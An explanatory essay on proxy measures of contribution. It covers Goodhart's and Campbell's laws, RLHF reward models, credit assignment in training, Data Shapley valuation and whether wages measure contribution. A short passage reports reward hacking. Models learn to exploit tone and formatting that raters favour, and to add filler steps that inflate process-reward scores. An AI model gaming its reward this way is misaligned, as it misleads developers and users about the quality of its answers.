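# Proxy measures of contribution in AI training and labour markets

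## Measures, targets and reward signals

A proxy measure is a quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily observe. Schools use test scores in place of learning, and central banks have used the money supply to manage inflation. Employers rely on proxies for good work, and AI developers rely on them for good answers, because checking quality directly takes more time and expertise than collecting a number. Once pay or training depends on that number, workers and models are rewarded for anything that raises it, even if it does not improve the work.

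A company that wants its language model to give correct and useful answers cannot check millions of them by hand, so it may ask people to compare a sample of answers in pairs, train a second model to predict which answer they would prefer, and then train the language model to score highly with that second model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what goes wrong in this kind of training, lists an authoritative tone and tidy formatting among the features that won people's approval and that training then exploits. A language model can learn to add both without making its answers more correct.

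In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995) describes a workplace counterpart at a large American insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but underpaid policyholders complained loudly while overpaid ones mostly kept quiet. It also tracked the share of claims paid within two days, which discouraged staff from writing to physicians to ask which operation had taken place. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

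Economists call the party who wants something done the principal, and the party who does it the agent. The insurer and the AI developer are principals. The claims handler is an agent, and so is the language model. The target is what the principal cares about: an accurate payment, a correct and useful answer. The proxy is the measurable quantity that takes the target's place, here the complaint count or the second model's score. (In everyday speech a "target" is often an official number to hit, such as a sales target. That number is itself a proxy, and "quota" is a clearer name for it.)

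A proxy can differ from its target without doing harm. Wang and colleagues count a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the true objective's ranking of the possible answers. A score that gave every answer half its true worth would keep that ranking, but one that placed a confident wrong answer above a hesitant right one would be misspecified, even if it agreed closely with the true objective elsewhere.

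The same number can be used to describe something, to make decisions, or to set pay and train models. An insurer might count complaints only to describe its performance in an annual report. If it uses the count to decide which office to close, the staff of that office have a stake in the figure even though their pay doesn't depend on it. If raises depend on the count, the stake is personal and permanent. Hood and Piotrowska analyse how such incentives affect reported figures in *Goodhart’s Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*. Where nobody gains from misreporting, the reported and true values probably agree. Once somebody gains from showing a rise or a fall, the reported value moves with the incentive. Figures from before and after are then no longer comparable, because any difference between them mixes a real change with a change in reporting.

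An incentive scheme works only through people who know and care about it, and Kerr grants that some employees will do their jobs well whatever the scheme rewards. Training differs from pay in that it does not require the model to know or care about the reward. Each update alters the model in the direction that raised the score, and the developer repeats the update many times.

### From comparisons to a reward signal

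The standard method of training on human preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a rater choosing the better of two answers to a question. Because raters compare answers instead of scoring them, they do not have to agree on what seven out of ten means.

The developer then fits a reward model to a large set of these choices. The reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a single number, *r*. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons:

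$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73 per cent, that a rater prefers A. The penalty used in fitting is the negative logarithm of the probability predicted for the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. A choice of B therefore pushes the two scores together much harder than a choice of A pushes them apart. Over many comparisons the gap settles where the predictions match the raters' choices, so a gap of 1 means that about 73 raters in 100 prefer A.

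Only the gap between two scores matters in the formula, because adding 10 to both leaves every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1.5 means nothing on its own. The gap measures how reliably people prefer one answer, not how much better that answer is. If 95 raters in 100 prefer the neater of two otherwise equal answers, the fitted gap is the logarithm of 95/5, about 2.9. If one answer in another pair contains a serious factual error, but only 70 raters in 100 choose the sound one because the rest fail to notice, the gap is about 0.85. The reward model would then reward neatness more than three times as much as correctness, while accurately modelling the raters. Any other biases the raters share enter the scores in the same way.

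In the last step the reward model's output becomes the reward signal, the number that training pushes the language model to increase. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call a model's way of choosing outputs its policy, written π. Wang and colleagues give the usual objective, which has a reward term and a penalty:

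$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, and the first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second term is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, normally the model before this training began. The number β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

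Lowering β lets the trained policy move further from the reference policy on the same scores. Suppose A and B, with the scores above, are the only possible answers, and the reference policy gives each half the time. The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 0.5, the trained policy gives A 88 per cent of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.33 nats. With β at 0.2, it gives A more than 99 per cent of the time, and the divergence is 0.65 nats.

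The penalty is there because the reward model has learned from a limited set of answers. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation drives the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score is mostly extrapolation and superficial features can dominate it. The penalty keeps the policy closer to the kinds of outputs the reward model was trained on, but it does not correct scoring errors on those outputs. In the toy case, if B was in fact the better answer, every value of β still moves the policy towards A, only by different amounts.

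Developers now use other sources of reward as well, and in each of them a number or a choice is a proxy for what the developer wants. Some replace the human raters with an AI judge, which costs less but passes on the judge's blind spots. For mathematics and code, automatic checks can compare an answer with the known solution or run the program against tests. Rubrics break a judgement into criteria, which a person or a model marks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons, though Wang and colleagues regard the underlying optimisation as much the same.

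### Measures of work

The simplest labour proxy is a piece count, such as the number of garments sewn, cases closed or papers published. Counts are easy to collect and hard to dispute, but they show little about what went into each unit. When one employment office judged its staff by the number of cases they handled, staff conducted quick interviews that did not lead to jobs. Judging staff by job placements, which seems closer to the office's purpose, led them to concentrate on the clients who were easiest to place and neglect those who most needed help.

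A quota sets a target for a measured quantity, and the choice of unit matters a great deal. When Soviet planners set factory output by weight, factories made the heaviest products they could, and when planners set it by number of items, factories made the easiest ones. Hood and Piotrowska retell the best-known example, a possibly apocryphal 1950s cartoon in the magazine *Krokodil* in which a nail factory meets its annual tonnage with one enormous nail.

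Ratings replace the count with a person's judgement. A supervisor or customer can notice things that a count misses, such as patience with a difficult client, but can also make mistakes that a count would not. Automatic checks in AI training resemble piece counts in being narrow and consistent, while a reward model is closer to a rating turned into a formula and applied at very large scale.

Wages are unusual on this list because nobody designs them to measure anything. They result from bargaining, competition and law. People still treat them as a measure of what a worker contributes, and economists have long disputed how far this is justified.

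### Four early warnings

The modern discussion goes back to a handful of texts from the 1970s, and they do not all make the same claim.

Kerr argued in an article first published in 1975 that many organisations reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, and that they do so from the start, not because a once-good measure has decayed. The insurance company is again the clearest case. It gave an "outstanding" worker a raise of 5 per cent, an above-average one 4 per cent, and one guilty of gross negligence 3 per cent. Since no section could have more than two outstanding workers, the quality of most people's work changed their raise by only one percentage point. But a worker with three absences in six months lost the whole raise. The company hoped for good performance, but its raises mainly rewarded attendance. They didn't reward even that reliably, because the rule counted occasions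 rather than days, so a worker close to the limit could extend a second absence until the first had dropped out of the six-month window.

Kerr traces such schemes to managers' liking for simple, countable standards, to the greater visibility of some behaviour, and to a concern for fairness or morality over efficiency. He adds hypocrisy, where the rewarder sometimes gets what it wants and only claims to want something else. His evidence consists of vivid cases, and he does not estimate how common the problem is. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals and may need to reward one while hoping for the other. If they are right, a mismatch between rewards and stated hopes is not by itself proof of a mistake.

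In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that in the early 1970s central banks began using the money supply as a guide for controlling inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals explained some of this, but the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for purposes of control.

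Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis. Its mechanism resembles the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people change their behaviour when the rules change, so relationships observed under the old rules mislead under the new ones. Goodhart adds that the authorities also change their own behaviour, or ignore manipulation, so that they can report success. Some of the pattern may occur without any change in behaviour. If a bank picks the measure with the steadiest record, that record is probably due partly to luck, and the measure will tend to be less steady afterwards.

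In 1976 Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who wrote about evaluating social programmes, argued that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. This applies to any indicator used in decisions, whether or not pay depends on it. His example was Chicago, where people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census for political decisions until shortly before he wrote. He said his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's law arguably predates Goodhart's; versions of it go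 back to 1969.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not from Goodhart. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audit in British universities, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A year earlier, in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, Hoskin had written that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

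Strathern's version is a stronger claim than Goodhart's. Goodhart said that a relationship between two quantities tends to break down under pressure. The measurements themselves can stay accurate. A bank may go on measuring its money supply accurately after the link with inflation has gone, just as the insurer's count of complaints could be exact and still reveal little about accurate payment. In Strathern's version, the measure itself becomes a bad one as soon as anyone aims at it, regardless of how strong the pressure is. Wang and colleagues quote the popular wording, but the training they describe fits Goodhart's better, because higher scores go with better answers at first and the two diverge only as the optimisation grows strong.

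## What counts as a contribution

The insurance company in Kerr's example knew it wanted to pay claims accurately, but it measured accuracy badly. An employer who wants to pay people for what they contribute has a further difficulty, because "contribution" has several exact meanings that can give very different numbers for the same person in the same job. A proxy can therefore fail because nobody has decided which meaning it should track.

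Worker A makes 20 units a day alone, worker B makes 40 alone, and together they make 100. A's contribution could be 20, 40, 60 or, if somebody else could have done A's job almost as well, as little as 6.

Economists usually define a worker's contribution as their marginal product, the extra output from adding that worker with everything else held fixed. If adding A to B raises output from 40 to 100, A's marginal product is 60. The philosopher Behrle notes in *Desert and Economic Interdependence* that the standard definition assumes that the firm does not replace A and that it rearranges its other workers and equipment as efficiently as it can. The 40 is therefore B's output after adjusting to A's absence, not B's output immediately after A leaves.

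The counterfactual contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without this person. If the post would have stayed empty, it is 60 again. If the firm would have hired C instead, and B and C would have made 94, it is 6. The 60 matters to a firm thinking of abolishing the post, and the 6 to a firm choosing between A and C, or to A when wondering how much difference taking the job would make.

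By the same reasoning, B's marginal product is 80. A's 60 and B's 80 add up to 140, but the pair makes only 100. Both figures include the 40 units that exist only because A and B work together. *Individual contribution and just compensation* (1988) notes that marginal contributions add up to total output only in very special cases. A firm that paid A and B their full marginal products would pay out more than they produce.

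The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, avoids this by averaging. Imagine the members joining the team one at a time and credit each with the output they add on arrival. The order matters: *The Shapley value*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a bulk-buying group, where the founders pay the set-up costs and latecomers enjoy the discount. So the calculation runs through every possible order and takes the mean. If A arrives first, A adds 20 and B adds 80. If B arrives first, B adds 40 and A adds 60. A's Shapley value is the average of 20 and 60, which is 40, and B's is 60. For a team *N* of *n* members, where *V*(*S*) is the output of a group *S*, the general formula is:

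$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\right]$$

The shares always add up to the total. According to *Individual contribution and just compensation*, this is the only rule that meets that condition, treats equal contributors equally, and makes each share depend only on the member's own additions to output.

These conditions do not determine who belongs to the team. Suppose C would also make 20 alone and could do the same job as A, so having both adds nothing over having one. If the calculation includes C as a third member, A's value falls from 40 to about 19, and C gets about 16 without having done any work.

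### Joint production

If an operation needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, it can't go ahead without either one, so each has a marginal product of one whole operation. Behrle accepts this result for any two inputs that are both necessary. It looks absurd only if responsibility comes in a fixed quantity, an assumption that the philosopher Alex Kaiserman calls the "pie fallacy". Pay, however, does have to be divided from a limited amount of money.

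If an operation needs both a surgeon and an anaesthetist, the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. If it needs five people, each gets a fifth, whatever their training or hours, because the formula uses only the outputs of possible teams. If a second anaesthetist is on duty when one is enough, both anaesthetists have a marginal product of zero, since the operation would go ahead without either one, while the surgeon's is still one. The Shapley values become two-thirds for the surgeon and a sixth for each anaesthetist, even though the first anaesthetist may have done the same work in both cases.

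Behrle's main example is a worker whose output depends on the combined work of many others. A hundred people build a house that multiplies any wheat placed inside it by a hundred, and no single person's load of mud or thatch affects whether the house gets built. Ninety-nine of them then bring one bushel each and the last brings ten, so the last worker's marginal product is 1,000 bushels and each of the others' is 100. Behrle objects that the others' marginal products include nothing for helping to build the house. He thinks real economies resemble this case. For example, an investment analyst's spreadsheets are valuable because of a large system of other people's work. In *You Didn't Earn That*, a shorter essay, he adds that the problem comes from depending on a group. If the analyst depended on one indispensable colleague, that colleague's marginal product would be just as large as the analyst's.

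The Shapley value does include credit for building the house, because in some orders of joining, a given worker's load is the one that completes it. But the result depends on how many workers the house needs. Suppose a group too small to build it keeps its own wheat. If the house needs 99 workers, the productive worker's share is about 127 bushels and each of the others gets about 109. If 50 are enough, the shares are about 563 and 104. Paying on this basis would require knowing what would have happened with half the workforce missing, which no firm's records contain.

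Work that prevents a harm is also hard to credit when someone else would have done it. If a safety inspector finds a gas leak that a colleague would have found an hour later, before it did any damage, she clearly prevented the accident, but the outcome would have been the same without her. Philosophers call this preemption. The definition of marginal product excludes replacements from outside the firm but, as Behrle points out, not colleagues who would have stepped in.

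Suppose a plant has two inspectors, each of whom independently catches 90 of every 100 leaks. Together they catch 99, so each has a marginal product of 9 leaks and a Shapley value of 49.5. The marginal product is the relevant measure for a manager who is considering dismissing one inspector. But if the manager dismisses both because each seemed to contribute so little, the plant misses 99 more leaks, rather than the 18 obtained by adding their marginal products.

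In a 1982 essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Morning Must Read* (2014), the economist Amartya Sen argued that when production is interdependent, marginal accounting does not "show" which resource has "produced" how much, and he called the supposed fact a fiction. In the same passage he granted that such accounting, when it is consistent, helps in deciding how to use additional resources. A firm deciding whether to add A to B needs to know that output will rise by 60 and what A will cost, but not which of them produced the 60.

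Behrle replies that Sen has refuted only a crude reading of marginal product. A marginal product of one chair may still measure how important the worker was as a partial cause of total output, even if there is no particular chair that the worker built. This seems right, and it makes A's 60 a meaningful number, but it gives no way to divide the 100, which a pay scheme has to do. Whether actual wages match marginal products is a separate question.

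### Dividing one reward among many steps

AI developers meet the same problem when the reward signal is a single number for a whole answer. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for working out which parts of the answer earned the reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers, reports that a language model's answer runs from about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an easy mathematics problem to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem.

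Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, gives every part of an answer the same credit. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer's credit is its reward minus the group's average. If two answers in eight are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. Every token in a right answer then gets a credit of +0.75, and every token in a wrong one gets −0.25. Training therefore also reinforces mistaken steps in right answers. Over many answers these errors in credit partly cancel, because bad steps turn up more often in wrong answers, and Zhang judges that the method works reasonably well for a single piece of reasoning.

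Giving every action in a task the same reward works much less well for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. These tasks take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns the signal about any one action is roughly 100 times weaker, relative to the noise, than in a single-turn task. In one experiment described in the survey, models trained this way ended up repeating themselves.

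Finer methods estimate something close to a marginal product for each step. VinePPO, from 2025, has the model write several new continuations from a point in the answer and uses their average reward as the value of that position. Credit is the difference between the actual result and this value. Sixteen continuations at each of 1,000 points would require 16,000 extra runs for one answer. SPRO, from the same year, removes a step and measures how far the chance of a correct answer falls. SPRO reports 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO. Removal has the same weakness as the marginal product of the two inspectors. If two steps establish the same fact, removing either changes little, so both get almost no credit. SCAR uses the Shapley value of each segment of the answer, which would share the credit between the two steps. An exact calculation for 20 segments would need more than a million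 combinations, so SCAR uses a sample of them.

Developers can also train a process reward model, which scores each step directly. Using it takes little compute, but its scores are a new proxy for contribution. If training rewards the sum of the scores of all the steps to come, a model can raise its reward by adding safe steps that score well but contribute nothing to a correct answer. A 2025 method called PURE uses the lowest of those scores instead of the sum, so extra steps cannot make up for an error.

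An agent's logs may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example, which a website with two buttons can illustrate. A hidden condition determines which button the agent presses, with equal probability for each, and the task always succeeds. In one possible world, button 1 would work on every attempt, but button 2 would work only on the attempts where the agent in fact pressed it. In another, the buttons are swapped. The logs are identical in both worlds, but always pressing button 1 would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always pressing button 2 in the first world, and 50 points less often in the second.

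To measure an action's contribution, a researcher has to restore the exact state before it, including the hidden part, and run the alternatives from there. The result still depends on which alternative the researcher picks and how the model continues afterwards. A tool call may contribute a lot compared with doing nothing but almost nothing compared with the model's next-best call, just as A's contribution is 60 if the post stays empty and 6 if C fills it.

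### Valuing training data

A trained model is also a joint product of its training data, and the people who wrote or collected the data may want a share of the proceeds. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, treats training examples as the team members in the Shapley formula. *V*(*S*) is then the performance, on held-out test cases, of a model trained only on the set *S*.

An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible subset of the examples, and 30 examples already have more than a billion subsets. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes the original shortcut, which is to shuffle the examples, add them one at a time, record each improvement, and stop when further additions hardly matter, then average the results over many shuffles. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) values whole data sources instead of single examples, using 64 random orders and a small stand-in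 model. The stand-in reduces computation, but the method then measures the data's effect on the stand-in.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, found a way to avoid retraining. They estimate how much each example reduced the error on a chosen set of test text in each of the many small updates that make up training, then add up the estimates. Their simplest version took barely longer than ordinary training. They tried it on GPT-2, a small model even then, with a public collection of text called the Pile. When they removed the roughly 16 per cent of training passages that had negative values, the model reached the same test error in about 25 per cent fewer steps. A Wikipedia passage about a musician ranked around 140th of some 320,000 for its contribution to a story on a similar topic that shared almost none of its wording. They conclude that authors may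 deserve payment even when a model copies nothing. However, the method needs its test text before training starts, and different text would give different values. *Data Optimization for LLMs*, an October 2026 survey, still lists only approximations and substitute scores for large language models, including one approach that prompts a language model for a quick estimate.

Even an accurate Data Shapley score can be a poor guide to choosing data. In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain why picking the highest-scoring examples sometimes does no better than picking at random. Each score is a single number, so examples that help in different ways can have the same score, and the highest-scoring examples may be duplicates or all come from one category. They instead score each example separately on each test case and give less weight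 to examples that help where the selected data already do well. This substantially improved selection in their experiments.

Payment raises a different difficulty, because the score depends on choices that have no right answer. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of a standard regression with 100 input variables, which has no unique solution on fewer than 100 records. The formula still requires a performance figure for subsets that small, so the analyst has to choose how to supply one, perhaps by using a different method or by treating the subsets as worthless. In a credit dataset, changing only the cut-off below which subsets counted as worthless could move the median record's payout by about five times the average payout, and some payouts by up to fifteen times the average. An analyst who wanted to favour certain contributors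 could try several defensible settings and keep the one that paid those contributors most.

Leave-one-out scoring measures an example's marginal product. It takes far fewer training runs than Shapley and doesn't need performance figures for models trained on tiny subsets. But two identical examples can both score zero, because removing either one alone doesn't hurt the model. More generally, *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) finds that sellers earn more under leave-one-out than under Shapley when their data complement each other, and less when their data are similar.

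Contributors can also manipulate the shares. If two datasets are both indispensable, each owner's Shapley share is half. An owner who splits their dataset between two companies, so that the model needs all three pieces, collects two-thirds. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) proposes valuing an owner's data as the sum of the values of the individual examples, which removes the gain from splitting. That defence assumes the examples stay the same. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) deals with owners who also duplicate or paraphrase their data, or generate synthetic variants, and submit the results under several names.

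## Income as a measure of contribution

An old argument holds that competition makes wages a measure of what each worker contributes. It runs as follows.

1. In a competitive market, a worker's pay equals the value of their marginal product.
2. That value captures everything the work adds for other people.
3. What other people will pay for something shows how valuable it is.
4. So a person's income measures their contribution.

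Bidding between employers links pay to marginal product. Suppose one more baker adds £30 an hour to a bakery's sales, after the cost of flour and fuel, but bakers earn only £20. A rival bakery can offer £21 and still gain £9 an hour. Offers rise until the wage is about £30, which is the baker's marginal product multiplied by the price of bread. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article *Are Our Earnings Really Our 'Just Deserts'?* describes this equation as the labour-market benchmark that economics students learn and the basis of the standard defence of income inequality.

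The marginal products of A and B added up to more than the pair made. That problem disappears when each worker is a small part of a large firm and doubling all the inputs exactly doubles the output. Suppose output is *K*<sup>0.3</sup>*L*<sup>0.7</sup>, where *K* is the number of machines and *L* the number of workers. With 100 of each, the firm makes 100 units. One more worker adds about 0.7 of a unit and one more machine about 0.3. Paying each worker their marginal product therefore takes 70 units, and paying the machines' owners the marginal product of each machine takes the remaining 30.

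The American economist John Bates Clark gave the classic version of the argument that income measures contribution in *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899). He was answering the charge that employers live by exploiting labour. He claimed that a market without friction would give every worker and every owner of capital the wealth that each creates.

The best-known recent version of the argument that income measures contribution is Gregory Mankiw's *Defending the One Percent* (2013). Mankiw imagines a society in which everyone has the same income until an entrepreneur, such as J. K. Rowling with the Harry Potter books, creates something that everybody wants to buy for $100. Each buyer is better off because they prefer the product to the money, and the entrepreneur becomes very rich. Mankiw adds that people would earn the value of their marginal products in a competitive economy without spillovers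 or public goods. His example does not quite fit that economy, because copyright lets an author charge far more than it costs to print another copy. The example depends on buyers' free choice, not on pay equalling marginal product.

David Miller offers the most careful philosophical version of the view that income measures contribution, in *Principles of Social Justice* (1999) and earlier books. He treats the price a service would fetch in a properly competitive market as a guide to how much it benefits its recipients. He doesn't defend every actual salary, and he excludes gains from monopoly.

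### Employers' power and economic rents

The bakery story assumes that a baker can easily move to a rival. If few rivals exist, or moving is costly, an employer can pay less than the marginal product without losing everyone. Economists call this monopsony power. Suppose a warehouse employs 20 people at £15 an hour and has to raise the wage to £15.50 to attract one more. If it pays everybody the same rate, the new worker costs £15.50 plus an extra 50p for each of the other 20, or £25.50 in all. The warehouse will hire only if the worker adds at least that much, so in the end it pays people well below what the last one adds. The general formula is:

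$$w = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times \text{value of the marginal product}$$

Here *w* is the wage and ε is the percentage rise in the number of willing workers when the employer raises the wage by 1 per cent. Under perfect competition, ε is infinite and workers get all of what they add. If ε is 2, they get two-thirds.

Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein (2022), in *Monopsony in the U.S. Labor Market*, estimated that workers at the average American manufacturing plant earn about 65 cents of each extra dollar they generate. According to a US Treasury review of research published the same year, employers' market power typically lowers wages by roughly 20 per cent relative to the competitive level. Dube, Jacobs, Naidu and Suri (2020) estimated a labour supply elasticity (ε) of about 0.1 for small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, even though workers there can switch employers with one click.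 An employer who fully exploited this low elasticity would pay workers about 9 per cent of the value of their work.

Income can rank people's contributions incorrectly because the gap between pay and marginal product varies between employers. If every employer paid 65 cents on the dollar, a worker who added twice as much would still earn twice as much. But Yeh and colleagues found that larger plants pay workers further below their marginal product, so two people who add the same amount can earn different wages because of where they work.

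Pay can also overstate contribution. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) found that US workers in occupations that require a government licence earn about 18 per cent more than otherwise similar workers. Licences may raise quality, but they also limit the number of workers, and the fewer plumbers a town allows, the more an extra plumber is worth to it. A plumber's wage can then equal their marginal product, even though much of that product exists only because the rules keep other plumbers out.

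Economic rent is the part of a payment beyond what was needed to bring the work, land or machine into use. *Do People Deserve their Economic Rents?* (Mulligan, 2018) uses the example of the baseball pitcher Clayton Kershaw, who earned $33 million a year and would presumably have played for much less. Most of that salary is rent, even though he trained hard and the tax authorities class it all as earned income. The part that repays years of practice is not rent, because he would not have practised without the prospect of it. Rent is also distinct from the gap between pay and marginal product that monopsony creates. If Kershaw added $33 million to his team's revenue, his pay equalled his marginal product and was still mostly rent.

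The amount of rent also depends on other employers' offers. If someone would work for €100 an hour and is paid €121, €21 of that is rent. If another company then offers €120, only €1 of the same pay is rent, although neither the person nor the work has changed.

The economist Nancy Folbre, whose paper INET summarises, thinks the debate about rents concentrates too much on bad behaviour. *Just Deserts?* describes a more ordinary source of unequal pay, differences in bargaining power by citizenship, class, race and gender. Mankiw accepts that some high incomes come from gaming the system, but doubts that this explains much at the top. He argues that if weak boards were the reason for chief executives' pay, closely held companies would pay far less because their owners can watch managers directly, but these companies don't pay far less.

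Many workers' wages cannot be compared with an independent measure of their output. State schools and armies do not sell their services, so national accountants value those services largely at what they cost to provide, which is mostly pay. Income matches measured output in these sectors because of how output is measured.

### Gains and losses for people outside the sale

Even a wage that equals the marginal product measures only what buyers pay the employer. A teacher's work also benefits the people her pupils later work with, and a factory worker's output may come with smoke that the neighbours breathe. Economists call these effects externalities or spillovers.

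Some work earns money mainly by moving it from one person to another. A trader who learns of a crop failure one second before everyone else can make a fortune by buying grain in that second. The trader's profit comes from the sellers, and society gains almost nothing because the grain reaches the same people at nearly the same time. Other traders then spend heavily to be even faster.

*Taxation and the Allocation of Talent* (Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl, 2017) collects estimates of spillovers by profession, which tend to be negative for high-paying professions and positive for low-paying ones. An earlier draft became well known through Rutger Bregman's *Utopia for Realists*, which quotes it as showing that each dollar earned in banking destroys about 60 cents elsewhere, while each dollar earned in research creates at least five. If those figures were right, a researcher on $80,000 would contribute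 more than ten times as much as a banker on the same salary. Lockwood and colleagues stress that the estimates are very uncertain, and because they are averages for whole professions, they are a poor guide to any one banker's contribution.

William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) compares profits with productivity growth in American business between 1948 and 2001, and estimates that innovating firms kept about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit of their innovations. Nearly all the rest reached consumers through lower prices and better goods. Defenders of large fortunes like this result because it implies that successful innovators earn far less than they contribute, but it also weakens the case for using income to measure contribution. A baker in a competitive market whose work adds £30 of value earns the full £30, while an innovating firm earns about one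 forty-fifth of the value it adds, so a pound of income represents very different contributions in the two cases.

Mankiw accepts that spillovers break the link between income and contribution. Under his theory, taxes on harmful activity and subsidies for beneficial research are justified because they bring private returns closer to social ones. This is a sensible way to correct incentives, but it requires estimating each activity's spillover from something other than its price. Anyone with such estimates could use them to measure contribution directly, without relying on income.

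### Whose money, and which work

Suppose a tutor has one free hour. One family offers £80 to polish a strong pupil's exam technique, and another can offer only £15 to help a child who can barely read. By the income measure, the first lesson contributes more than five times as much, but the difference could come entirely from how much each family can afford.

Eflornithine cures the late stage of sleeping sickness, but its manufacturer stopped making it in the 1990s because the patients, mostly poor people in rural Africa, were not a profitable market. The same compound slows facial hair growth, and a cream containing it went on sale in the United States in the early 2000s. In 2001, after a campaign by Médecins Sans Frontières, the company that then owned the drug agreed to supply it free for sleeping sickness. An income measure would credit the chemists who made the cream but not those who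 might have made the cure.

The economist Frank Knight argued in *The Ethics of Competition* (1923) that a product's money value reflects buyers' tastes, their purchasing power and the availability of substitutes, none of which has much to do with its ethical value. Using prices to show that people's incomes match their contributions is also circular. Prices depend on who has money, so the argument already assumes that existing incomes are acceptable weights for buyers' preferences. Mankiw's thought experiment avoids this circularity by starting from equal incomes, but only for the first sale. Once the entrepreneur is rich, the next inventor has a reason to work on what the entrepreneur wants.

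Defenders can reply that willingness to pay is still good evidence in ordinary cases. Most people buy bread, and how much they buy at £2.50 is better evidence of its worth to them than an official's guess. This seems right for comparing two bakers, but the evidence is much weaker for comparing a baker with a portrait painter whose clients are all millionaires.

Other work has no price. In the 1920s Arthur Pigou noted that national income falls if a man marries his housekeeper, even if she goes on doing the same housework. The UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that unpaid household work in 2016, including childcare, cooking, laundry and care for adults, was worth £1.24 trillion, or about 63 per cent of GDP. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis found that counting household production would have raised GDP in 2010 by about 26 per cent. The two estimates cover different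 activities and price the work differently. The British one mostly uses the price of comparable services, and the American one multiplies hours by a domestic worker's wage. Both rely on market prices for care, so if employers underpay carers, the figure for unpaid care is too low as well.

The argument for income as a measure of contribution still holds if it is limited to paid work. But for a parent who does three hours of paid work and eight hours of childcare a day, income then measures only about a quarter of the working day.

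### From contribution to desert

Clark and Mankiw also argue that people deserve what they earn. This conclusion does not follow from the four steps above, and some pro-market economists reject it.

Knight pointed out that income goes to whoever owns the productive ability or property. He wrote that people come to own these through "inheritance, luck, and effort, probably in that order of relative importance". Even if a voice is worth a million pounds to audiences, the singer did little to get it.

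In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek, a prominent defender of free markets, distinguished the value of a service to the people who receive it from the merit of the person who provides it, meaning their effort and intention. Markets pay for value, so someone who stumbles on a useful discovery may earn a fortune, while someone who works for years on a reasonable idea that fails may earn nothing. Hayek approved of this because prices direct people to where others want their work, and because rewarding merit would require an authority to judge how well each person had used their opportunities. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he also denied that a service has any single "value to society", since its value differs from buyer to buyer. On his view, a high income shows only that particular people were willing to pay.

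Mulligan takes the opposite position on merit, holding that justice means giving people what they deserve. He separates deserving an income from being entitled to it. His example is an executive whose contract promises €50 million for a year's work, who then drinks, makes bad decisions and bankrupts the company. The contract still entitles the executive to the money, but the executive does not deserve it, because what someone deserves does not depend on the rules.

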